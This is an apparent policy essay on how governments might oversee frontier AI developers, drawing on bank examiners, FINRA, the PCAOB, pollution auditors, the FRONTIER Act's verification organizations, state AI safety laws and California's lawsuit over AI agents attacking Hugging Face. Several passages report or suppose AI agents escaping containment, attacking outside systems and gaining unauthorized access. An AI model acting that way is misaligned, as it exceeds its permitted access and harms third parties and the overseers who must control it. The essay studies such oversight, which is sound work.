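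Such a fee would probably survive a constitutional challenge. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, without asking Congress each year. Payday lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's requirement that Congress appropriate federal money. The Supreme Court rejected their argument 7–2 in *CFPB v. CFSA* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to identify a source of money and a purpose. He noted that early Congresses had funded customs officers and the Post Office from the money each collected.

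Nine months after the bureau won secure funding, it nearly stopped working. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told employees to halt most of their work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment. In April the bureau's leaders ordered staff to cut examinations by half and tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of about 1,700 employees. Courts blocked most of the dismissals while the employees' union sued. In July Congress lowered the bureau's funding cap by almost half.

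In November 2025 the Justice Department concluded that the Federal Reserve's losses had left no earnings for the bureau to draw on. A judge disagreed in December, and Vought asked for $145 million the next month.

State attorneys general who sue under section 1042 do not replace the bureau's examiners. Fees would fund an AI agency even if Congress refused to, but the agency's director could still refuse to spend the money. Congress could require a minimum number of examinations, as it does for banks. Even then, a reluctant director could send inexperienced examiners or ignore what they found.

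### Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators can also be too slow when nobody is trying to stop them. Silicon Valley Bank had a California charter, and the state's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation supervised it jointly with the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. The bank put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the state closed the bank the next day.

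Examiners had already seen many of the problems. In 2021 they criticized the bank's plans for handling a cash shortage, and in 2022 they lowered its management rating. They spent more than seven months working on a memorandum of understanding but never delivered it. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

The Federal Reserve published its own review that April. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, concluded that examiners had not grasped how serious the problems were and had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix the ones they found. Some staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. The Government Accountability Office also found that regulators had been too slow to take stronger action. California's department reached a similar conclusion about itself in May and said it had not taken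 enough account of the bank's rapid growth.

The regulators had access, legal authority and much of the relevant information, but they did not force a remedy in time. In 1991, Congress had tried to prevent such delays by requiring regulators to restrict a bank when its capital falls below fixed levels and, in extreme cases, normally to close it within 90 days. The requirement did not help with Silicon Valley Bank because accounting rules let the bank leave most of its bond losses out of its capital ratios.

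### Evaluators inside the labs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

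Dave Karpf objected that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, and that banks that resist them face heavy fines. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that the proposal looked less like bank supervision than like the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He also expected that evaluators paid far less than the engineers beside them would end up applying for jobs at the lab.

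In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) answers the first objection by asking for legislation. He lists five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, resident evaluators, a limit on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace for the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes much of the detail. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test every frontier model.

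The government could also block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." In June the Commerce Department had cut off Anthropic's newest models by private letter, without such a procedure. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) describes the blocking power as close to a license to train when combined with Amodei's idea of stopping models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Such a license would be the equivalent of a bank charter. The FRONTIER Act requires only registration, and it allows emergency orders only when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

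The plan separates two jobs that a bank regulator combines. Outside organizations would supply the resident evaluators, and the government would hold the power to block a model. That could work if the evaluators had to report their findings to the government. If they reported mainly to the company, the government might not know when to block a model.

### The first voluntary evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began getting employee-like access at Anthropic in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR's team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto its conclusions.

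Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help competitors. That may well be true, but readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions. A bank keeps even more from the public, but it cannot withhold the evidence from the government.

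Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what resident evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. A compulsory fee paid to a government agency would be better than a contract, because a developer could not cancel it after a bad report.

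OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the assessors chosen but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. A statute would make that promise enforceable and set the same minimum level of access for every lab.

### The charge of regulatory capture

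David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that a large company was shaping rules to hurt smaller rivals. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He added that the plan would not work for the many small, customized models that businesses use.

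Banking offers some evidence that strict regulation discourages new entrants. Investors opened more than 100 new banks in a typical year before the 2008 financial crisis, but only a handful a year for most of the following decade. Stricter regulation may have discouraged some investors, although Federal Reserve economists have attributed most of the drop to low interest rates and a weak economy.

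Costs matter less if the law covers only the largest developers and the fee depends on size. Suppose each developer had six resident examiners, as many as METR sent to Anthropic, and three managers, lawyers or support staff. At $300,000 a person, the team would cost $2.7 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of what a company that just qualified for the FRONTIER Act's top tier would spend on AI development, which would average about $3.3 billion a year. For a company at the bottom of the middle tier, it would be about 0.8%. A startup below the thresholds would pay nothing.

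Exempting small developers has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Resident examiners would not address this problem well, because there would be far too many developers to send them to.

Sacks's point about cost is weaker than Karpf's about influence. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but tends to favor rules that match what Anthropic already does. Amodei's plan goes beyond that in some ways, because it would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas and that following the law should not protect a company from being sued. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to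 ask for either. Congress should still get its technical advice from people who do not work for the labs.

### How well the comparison holds

Resident examiners suit AI in some respects better than they suit banking. Placing six examiners at each of ten developers would take only 60 people, while the OCC has more than 2,000 examiners. AI also changes too fast for yearly visits, and much of the important evidence never leaves the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound, though Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion because it has been preparing to do embedded evaluation itself.

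The biggest difference is what examiners can measure. A bank examiner can compare capital with a legal minimum, but there is no agreed ratio for how well a lab contains its models. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, even to people with unusually good access. An examiner who thinks containment is weak may therefore face a long argument with engineers who know the system better. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank hesitated even though they had decades of banking standards to rely on.

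Congress could reduce the room for argument by starting with duties that are easier to check. An examiner can see whether a developer keeps complete logs and test whether an alarm goes off when a model tries to reach an outside server. Standards for judging a model's intentions or its most dangerous abilities will take longer to develop.

Trained people are also scarce. The OCC usually takes several years to train a new bank examiner, and AI examiners would have to learn a job that barely exists. Congress lets the OCC pay more than the ordinary federal salary scale and bars senior examiners from working for a bank for a year after leading its examinations. An AI agency would need both rules, though a one-year wait might not deter an examiner offered several times a government salary by a lab.

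Congress would also need to draft the right of access carefully. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a police demand for their guest records before the police can inspect them. Businesses with a long history of close regulation get less protection, but the Court had recognized only four such industries, including mining and firearms sales, and AI is not one of them. Congress could require frontier developers to register, much as banks need a charter, and make access a condition of registration. It could also let a developer ask a judge to review unusual demands.

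### What a resident would have seen in California

Suppose the California developer had resident examiners before its model escaped on March 1. They might have noticed the weak containment in February, before there was any incident to report. Because they could read the security alerts and the engineers' messages, they might have learned of the escape the day it happened. On March 4 they would have known that the company had missed its deadline. Without examiners there, the government heard nothing until an employee tipped it off in June.

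Examiners could also have missed the escape. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London, although dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. Senate investigators found that the bank had left the trades out of its regular reports to the OCC and that examiners had overlooked repeated breaches of risk limits. An AI developer could discuss an escape in a private channel or tell only a few engineers. Examiners would be more likely to notice an escape if the containment system automatically alerted them and the company at the same time.

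If the California company were small, it might have no resident team, just as examiners visit a small bank only every year or so.

The examiners would also have to act on what they saw. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't affect a company's decisions. An examiner who learned of the escape on March 1 could write a finding, wait for the company's reply and spend months drafting an agreement, as the examiners did at Silicon Valley Bank. Congress could prevent such delays by requiring examiners to notify the agency within 24 hours of learning that a model had escaped, and requiring the agency to order containment or explain to Congress in writing why it had not.

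## Private auditors licensed by the government

Examiners can work for private organizations instead of the government. In the securities industry, private organizations write rules, inspect firms and punish violations, all under a federal agency's supervision. The FRONTIER Act would give private bodies the narrower job of assessing frontier developers and reporting what they find. The government would keep the power to punish.

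### The brokers' regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a nonprofit corporation that regulates stockbrokers. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to it. FINRA has about 4,000 employees, oversees roughly 3,200 firms and gets most of its funding from the fees those firms pay.

FINRA writes rules for brokers, but most take effect only if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves them. FINRA's examiners can demand documents and testimony from any member, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. When FINRA's lawyers think a firm has broken a rule, they bring the case to a FINRA hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA imposed about $59 million in fines in 2024, down from about $89 million the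 year before.

FINRA's system would be hard to copy for frontier AI. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can risk offending any one of them. An AI body with five or ten members would depend on the fees, and probably the engineers, of each member.

### The auditors' regulator

Public companies must hire outside accountants to check their books, and Enron shows how this arrangement can fail. The company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. When an Andersen specialist objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took the specialist off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years.

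Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can fine them. Congress also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It still let companies choose and pay their own auditors, and relied on inspections to keep the auditors honest.

The PCAOB has had roughly 900 employees in recent years, and its 2026 budget is about $362 million. Public companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee, so its funding doesn't depend on the accounting firms it inspects. In 2024 it imposed more than $35 million in penalties, a record. KPMG's Dutch firm accounted for $25 million of that because hundreds of its staff had cheated on training exams.

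Its inspectors still find a lot of poor work. In 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, and 46% the year before, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But these firms work under detailed standards in a profession more than a century old, and AI auditors would have neither advantage.

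The PCAOB also has political opponents. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the proposal.

### How much power a private body can have

The private nondelegation doctrine allows private bodies to help a government agency regulate only if the agency stays in charge. It goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and most of the miners set working hours for the whole industry. In 1940, the Court upheld a replacement law under which boards of coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

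The doctrine does not threaten the PCAOB, which is private only in form. The SEC appoints its board, and both sides in a 2010 case agreed that the PCAOB counts as part of the government. FINRA is more vulnerable to a challenge under the doctrine.

FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, of charging customers unreasonable fees, including $5,000 a month to keep an account. It ordered Alpine to stop, decided Alpine had disobeyed, and began a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business at once, and a later win at the SEC could not have brought it back. The court let FINRA continue its hearing, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

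Appeals courts have disagreed more sharply about horse racing. In 2020 Congress put a private nonprofit in charge of doping and safety rules at racetracks, under FTC oversight. The federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down the law in 2022 because the FTC could not change the nonprofit's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court upheld the nonprofit's rulemaking role but rejected its enforcement role, because it could investigate, search stables and impose fines, with the FTC stepping in only at the end. Appeals courts in Cincinnati and St. Louis upheld the amended law because they thought the FTC could use its power over the rules to control enforcement too.

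The Supreme Court's most recent major decision on the doctrine, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a fund that pays for phone and internet service in rural areas, schools and libraries. The FCC runs the fund, but a private company estimates every quarter how much money it needs. The FCC uses the estimate to set what phone carriers must pay. The Court upheld this arrangement 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that the company is only an adviser because the FCC appoints its board, can revise its estimates and makes the final decision.

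Three days after deciding *Consumers' Research*, the Court vacated the New Orleans and St. Louis appeals courts' decisions on the amended horseracing law and told both courts to reconsider. *Consumers' Research* was of limited help to them because the company in that case estimated costs and did not investigate or punish anyone. The legal basis for a private body that only gives advice is therefore solid, but how much enforcement such a body can do on its own is much less certain.

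### What an IVO would do

The independent verification organizations (IVOs) in the FRONTIER Act would be mostly advisory. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a license applicant must submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan must explain how the applicant would measure a developer's risk management, recommend corrections and keep its methods up to date with the technology. The Under Secretary can issue a license only after finding that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

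A very large developer then hires a licensed IVO, which can ask for unredacted records, interviews and access to the developer's systems. A developer that refuses faces the same daily penalties as one that fails to report an escape.

At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. If the IVO recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that response. By day 30, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion.

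The IVO must report some findings without waiting six months. If new information convinces it that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must file an extra report within seven days. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who can then consider an emergency order. The Under Secretary can demand a new assessment at any time, for instance to check whether an earlier one was right.

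The bill controls IVOs much more closely than it controls the yearly compliance auditors, who check only whether a developer followed its own safety framework.

| | Yearly auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| License | None | Issued by the Under Secretary, who must revoke it for serious failures |
| Limits on access | The developer can restrict note-taking and copying and require review on its premises | Only reasonable limits, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
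| First to see the report | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary together |
| Conflicts of interest | No financial interest in either direction; pay cannot depend on the result | Left to regulations |
| Lawsuits by people a model harms | Ordinary law applies | Immune, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury |

The bill is inconsistent about whether the Under Secretary sees the full yearly audit. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted report, but another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publishing.

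The system is easier to defend in court because an IVO cannot fine a developer, order a correction or stop a model. The Justice Department, or a state attorney general who had opted in, would have to sue for any penalty, and only the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order. A developer could argue that an IVO's demand for records is itself enforcement, as the New Orleans court thought in the horseracing case. But an IVO cannot search a building or punish a refusal, and the government would have to go to court to make the developer cooperate.

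A law that let an IVO shut down a model by failing it would be much riskier. The developer would be in Alpine's position because it would lose its main product before any official had reviewed the private body's decision.

### Who picks the auditor

The July bill lets each developer choose and pay its own IVO. An IVO that wants its contract renewed has a reason to go easy on its client. Bullock expects this kind of arrangement to start a race to the bottom in which auditors compete to be the least demanding.

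The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. They randomly selected 233 of the plants for a reformed system, and the rest kept hiring auditors as before.

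Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors went back to repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 28%, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn how much they polluted.

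The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the better pay. Its results also may not fully apply to AI. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again the next day, but two competent IVOs could disagree in good faith about whether the same containment system was good enough. That makes a lenient report harder to detect, which seems to me a reason to worry more about who hires the auditor.

 

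Competition among auditors may not help either. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers could adapt. He wants those verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes," according to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office. But a 2013 study of 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, by Victor Bennett and three colleagues, found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. An AI developer could switch auditors, just as those drivers could switch garages.

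The July bill gives IVOs one reason to be candid. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. The immunity from lawsuits works against this incentive, because an IVO that carelessly missed a fatal flaw would owe the victims nothing. If only two or three organizations had licenses, the Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke one.

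Under the update that Trahan outlined in November, the government would assign IVOs to developers, which is the most important part of the Gujarat reform. But an administration could send a harsh IVO to a company it disliked and a lenient one to a company it favored. A lottery among qualified IVOs would prevent that, and requiring developers to pay a fee into a common fund would keep them from rewarding a friendly report. Congress should also fund repeat assessments, which the July text already allows the Under Secretary to order.

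### Too few qualified organizations

There may not be enough qualified organizations for a lottery. METR and Apollo Research have relevant experience but are small. Large consulting firms have the staff, but the Under Secretary might struggle to conclude that a firm like Accenture is independent of the AI industry while it invests alongside Anthropic. A strict independence test could exclude much of the available expertise, while a loose one could allow conflicts of interest like Arthur Andersen's with Enron.

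The shortage could also delay the whole system. A very large developer would have no duty to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, the duty would never begin. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report to Congress every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are, so Congress would at least know about a shortage. A better safeguard would be to have federal examiners do the assessments until enough private organizations qualify.

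### Recommendations that a developer can ignore

If an IVO finds that a developer's containment is inadequate and recommends a fix, the July bill requires the developer to respond in writing but does not clearly require it to carry out the fix. The developer could describe a weak plan, the IVO could call it inadequate, and the Under Secretary would receive a record of the disagreement. Unless the danger was imminent, the bill gives the government no obvious way to make the developer do more.

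Bullock saw the same gap in the June draft and doubted that courts would let an agency fill it by reading its rulemaking power broadly. The July bill does direct the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license." That phrase could refer to corrections by developers, but it appears among the rules for IVOs, and the bill's list of penalties doesn't mention a failure to make corrections.

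IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out that the June draft also gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. The July bill's emergency orders partly fill that gap, but they don't cover a serious weakness that is not yet an imminent danger.

The November update would add corrective orders. To stay within the private nondelegation doctrine, an official should review the IVO's recommendation, hear the developer's objections and make the final decision. If every recommendation were automatically binding, the IVO would in effect be regulating the developer. An Under Secretary with no engineers would have trouble doing a real review, so the government would need its own experts to issue corrective orders, even though private organizations did the assessments.

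### Illinois's audit mandate

Illinois has already passed a law requiring frontier developers to hire outside auditors. The auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence." But accepted standards for auditing AI safety barely exist, and the law doesn't explicitly authorize any state agency to write them. Illinois also has no licensing system like the one for IVOs, so a developer can hire any auditor it can plausibly call competent.

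Bullock thinks the mandate is well designed but that Illinois lacks the capacity to run a technical audit program for companies in other states. Without rules, Bullock argues, the main deterrent to a developer hiring a rubber-stamp auditor is the risk of a lawsuit after a disaster.

The FRONTIER Act would fix this for the largest developers but not for the middle tier. Its yearly audit requirement is worded much like Illinois's, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no clear power to license those auditors or set standards for their work. It forbids financial ties and payments that depend on the result, but a middle-tier developer could still choose a lenient auditor and replace a demanding one. Congress could extend the licensing rules to yearly auditors, or have a small federal office inspect their work, as the PCAOB does for accountants. Some evidence suggests that such inspections help.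 Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more willing to warn that a client might fail than auditors in countries that kept its inspectors out.

### If an IVO finds the escape

Suppose the California developer is large enough to need an IVO. Its model escapes on March 1, the developer misses the March 4 deadline, and on March 10 the IVO finds the escape in the security logs.

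If the IVO decides that day that the danger is imminent and catastrophic, it must tell the Commerce Secretary by March 13. If it decides only that its last favorable report no longer holds, the extra report is due by March 17. Either would reach the government months before the employee's tip in June. But both deadlines start when the IVO makes its decision, not when it discovers the escape, so an IVO that wanted to keep its client happy could take weeks to decide. If it concluded that the escape neither posed such a danger nor invalidated its last report, it could wait until its next regular report to tell the government.

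The IVO's power to refer violations to attorneys general would not help, because it covers only the section on verification, and the duty to report an escape is in a different section. The IVO could still describe the missing report in its own assessment. It might also be able to use the public's reporting channel, but the developer could accuse it of breaching confidentiality. The sponsors could solve this by letting IVOs refer violations of any part of the bill and requiring them to report an escape within 24 hours of finding it.

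An IVO can only find an escape that left a record. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but warns that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The July bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years. It does not expressly require developers to log what their models do, and its penalties for developers do not cover the record-keeping duty. A developer's poor logs could therefore prevent its IVO from finding an escape.

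## States enforcing their own AI safety laws

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, but California already has a frontier safety law in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. These states did not need permission from Congress. The bar on commandeering does not prevent them from enforcing these laws, because their officials are carrying out their own state's law.

### Three laws on one pattern

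Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, but she thought it lacked specifics and got the legislature to agree to amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act into line with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July.

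All three laws cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; some duties, including yearly outside audits, from 2028 |
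| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can write rules | No office can set safety standards | The new office | No agency has explicit power to set audit standards |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
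| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), calls the result "essentially a national framework." That fairly describes the paperwork, since a developer will probably write one safety framework and publish it everywhere, but it is less true of enforcement. New York's office can write regulations that turn a general duty into a detailed one, while California's Office of Emergency Services can do little more than designate federal reporting rules that developers may follow instead of the state's.

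### What the enforcing offices have

California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires, also takes AI incident reports from developers and the public under SB 53. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the office won't start publishing anonymized summaries until 2027, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. So outsiders have little way of knowing how many reports it has received. The office has begun to acquire some expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, now works there.

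The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has far more staff, because he runs the state's Department of Justice, which has more than 5,000 employees, over 1,000 of them lawyers. Few of them are likely to know how to read a model's logs. Hirst and Hossain reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

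New York chose its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, to oversee large AI developers because of its experience with complex, high-risk industries, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). The choice looks sensible. Since 2017 the department has required banks, insurers and other licensed companies to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, the same deadline that the RAISE Act sets. In 2020 its examiners found during a routine examination that Residential Mortgage Services, a Maine lender, had not reported a breach from the year before, and the company paid $1.5 million. But that lender had a New York license and had to admit the department's examiners. Assessing large developers and publishing a yearly report, which Government Technology says the new AI office will do, is different from sending examiners into the companies.

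Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law, the Daily Herald reported. The fees should provide some money for specialists, but the state will still have to recruit them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The biggest state case so far is over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

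According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI was testing experimental models that it knew could carry out cyberattacks on their own. It had left out safeguards it builds into its public models. Hundreds of agents running on the experimental models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that in the preceding weeks, OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping the test environment and misusing other people's computers. The company says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

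The complaint alleges that this was part of a pattern in which OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code and foreign government databases with health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

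Bonta had served an investigative subpoena on September 30. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If that is accurate, a large legal office with subpoena power sought the details for six weeks and still had to sue without a full list of incidents. It did learn the total number of incidents, which no public report had revealed.

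California is suing under two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring. The state's public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, which in this case would include the safe use of internet-connected computers.

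The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the violations.

Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major lab has identified. Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general. OpenAI has said that the incident did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its own customers' datasets.

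### Why the state used older laws

Bonta could use a breach of SB 53 to help show an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but the case does not depend on one. The front of the complaint names two other laws, and the state is not seeking SB 53's $1 million penalties.

This is probably because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the San Francisco legislator who wrote SB 53, considers its narrow scope a mistake. An earlier Wiener bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

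The Unfair Competition Law is much broader, but its penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. If a judge counted each of about 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts have also counted each misleading message to the public as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Those penalties, under this law and a related one on false advertising, were $1,250 for each of more than 200,000 violations.

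A court order could matter more than the money. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance judgment that made three companies pay to remove lead paint hazards from older homes, decades after they had sold the paint. OpenAI could argue that the attack is over and that it has since fixed its test environments. Bonta would have to persuade the judge that the danger continues, which may be why the complaint covers other incidents at such length.

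Other states are also relying on general law. At least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm to people who used ChatGPT. After the July attack, a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter that the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined the letter.

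Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but unlike Bonta, they must prove that they lost money or property because of the violation. Four advocacy organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it on November 12. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police, among other incidents. The groups want court orders, not damages.

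General law therefore lets a state act when its AI statute is too narrow or not yet in force. But it does little to help the state find out about an incident, because it doesn't require a developer to report an escape. California could sue over the attack on Hugging Face because Hugging Face noticed it and OpenAI announced it on July 21. A company that has made no promises about containment is also harder to accuse of deception.

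### Whether states can do the technical work

Charlie Bullock, who wants Congress to build a federal agency, doubts that state agencies can run complex technical programs for companies based elsewhere. Illinois is the best example, because none of the leading frontier developers is based there, yet from 2028 the state will need people who can judge whether an audit was done carefully.

Three states have enacted frontier AI laws while Congress has enacted none, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. This legislative record is a weak answer to Bullock, because copying another state's statute takes much less expertise than checking whether a lab's logs are complete.

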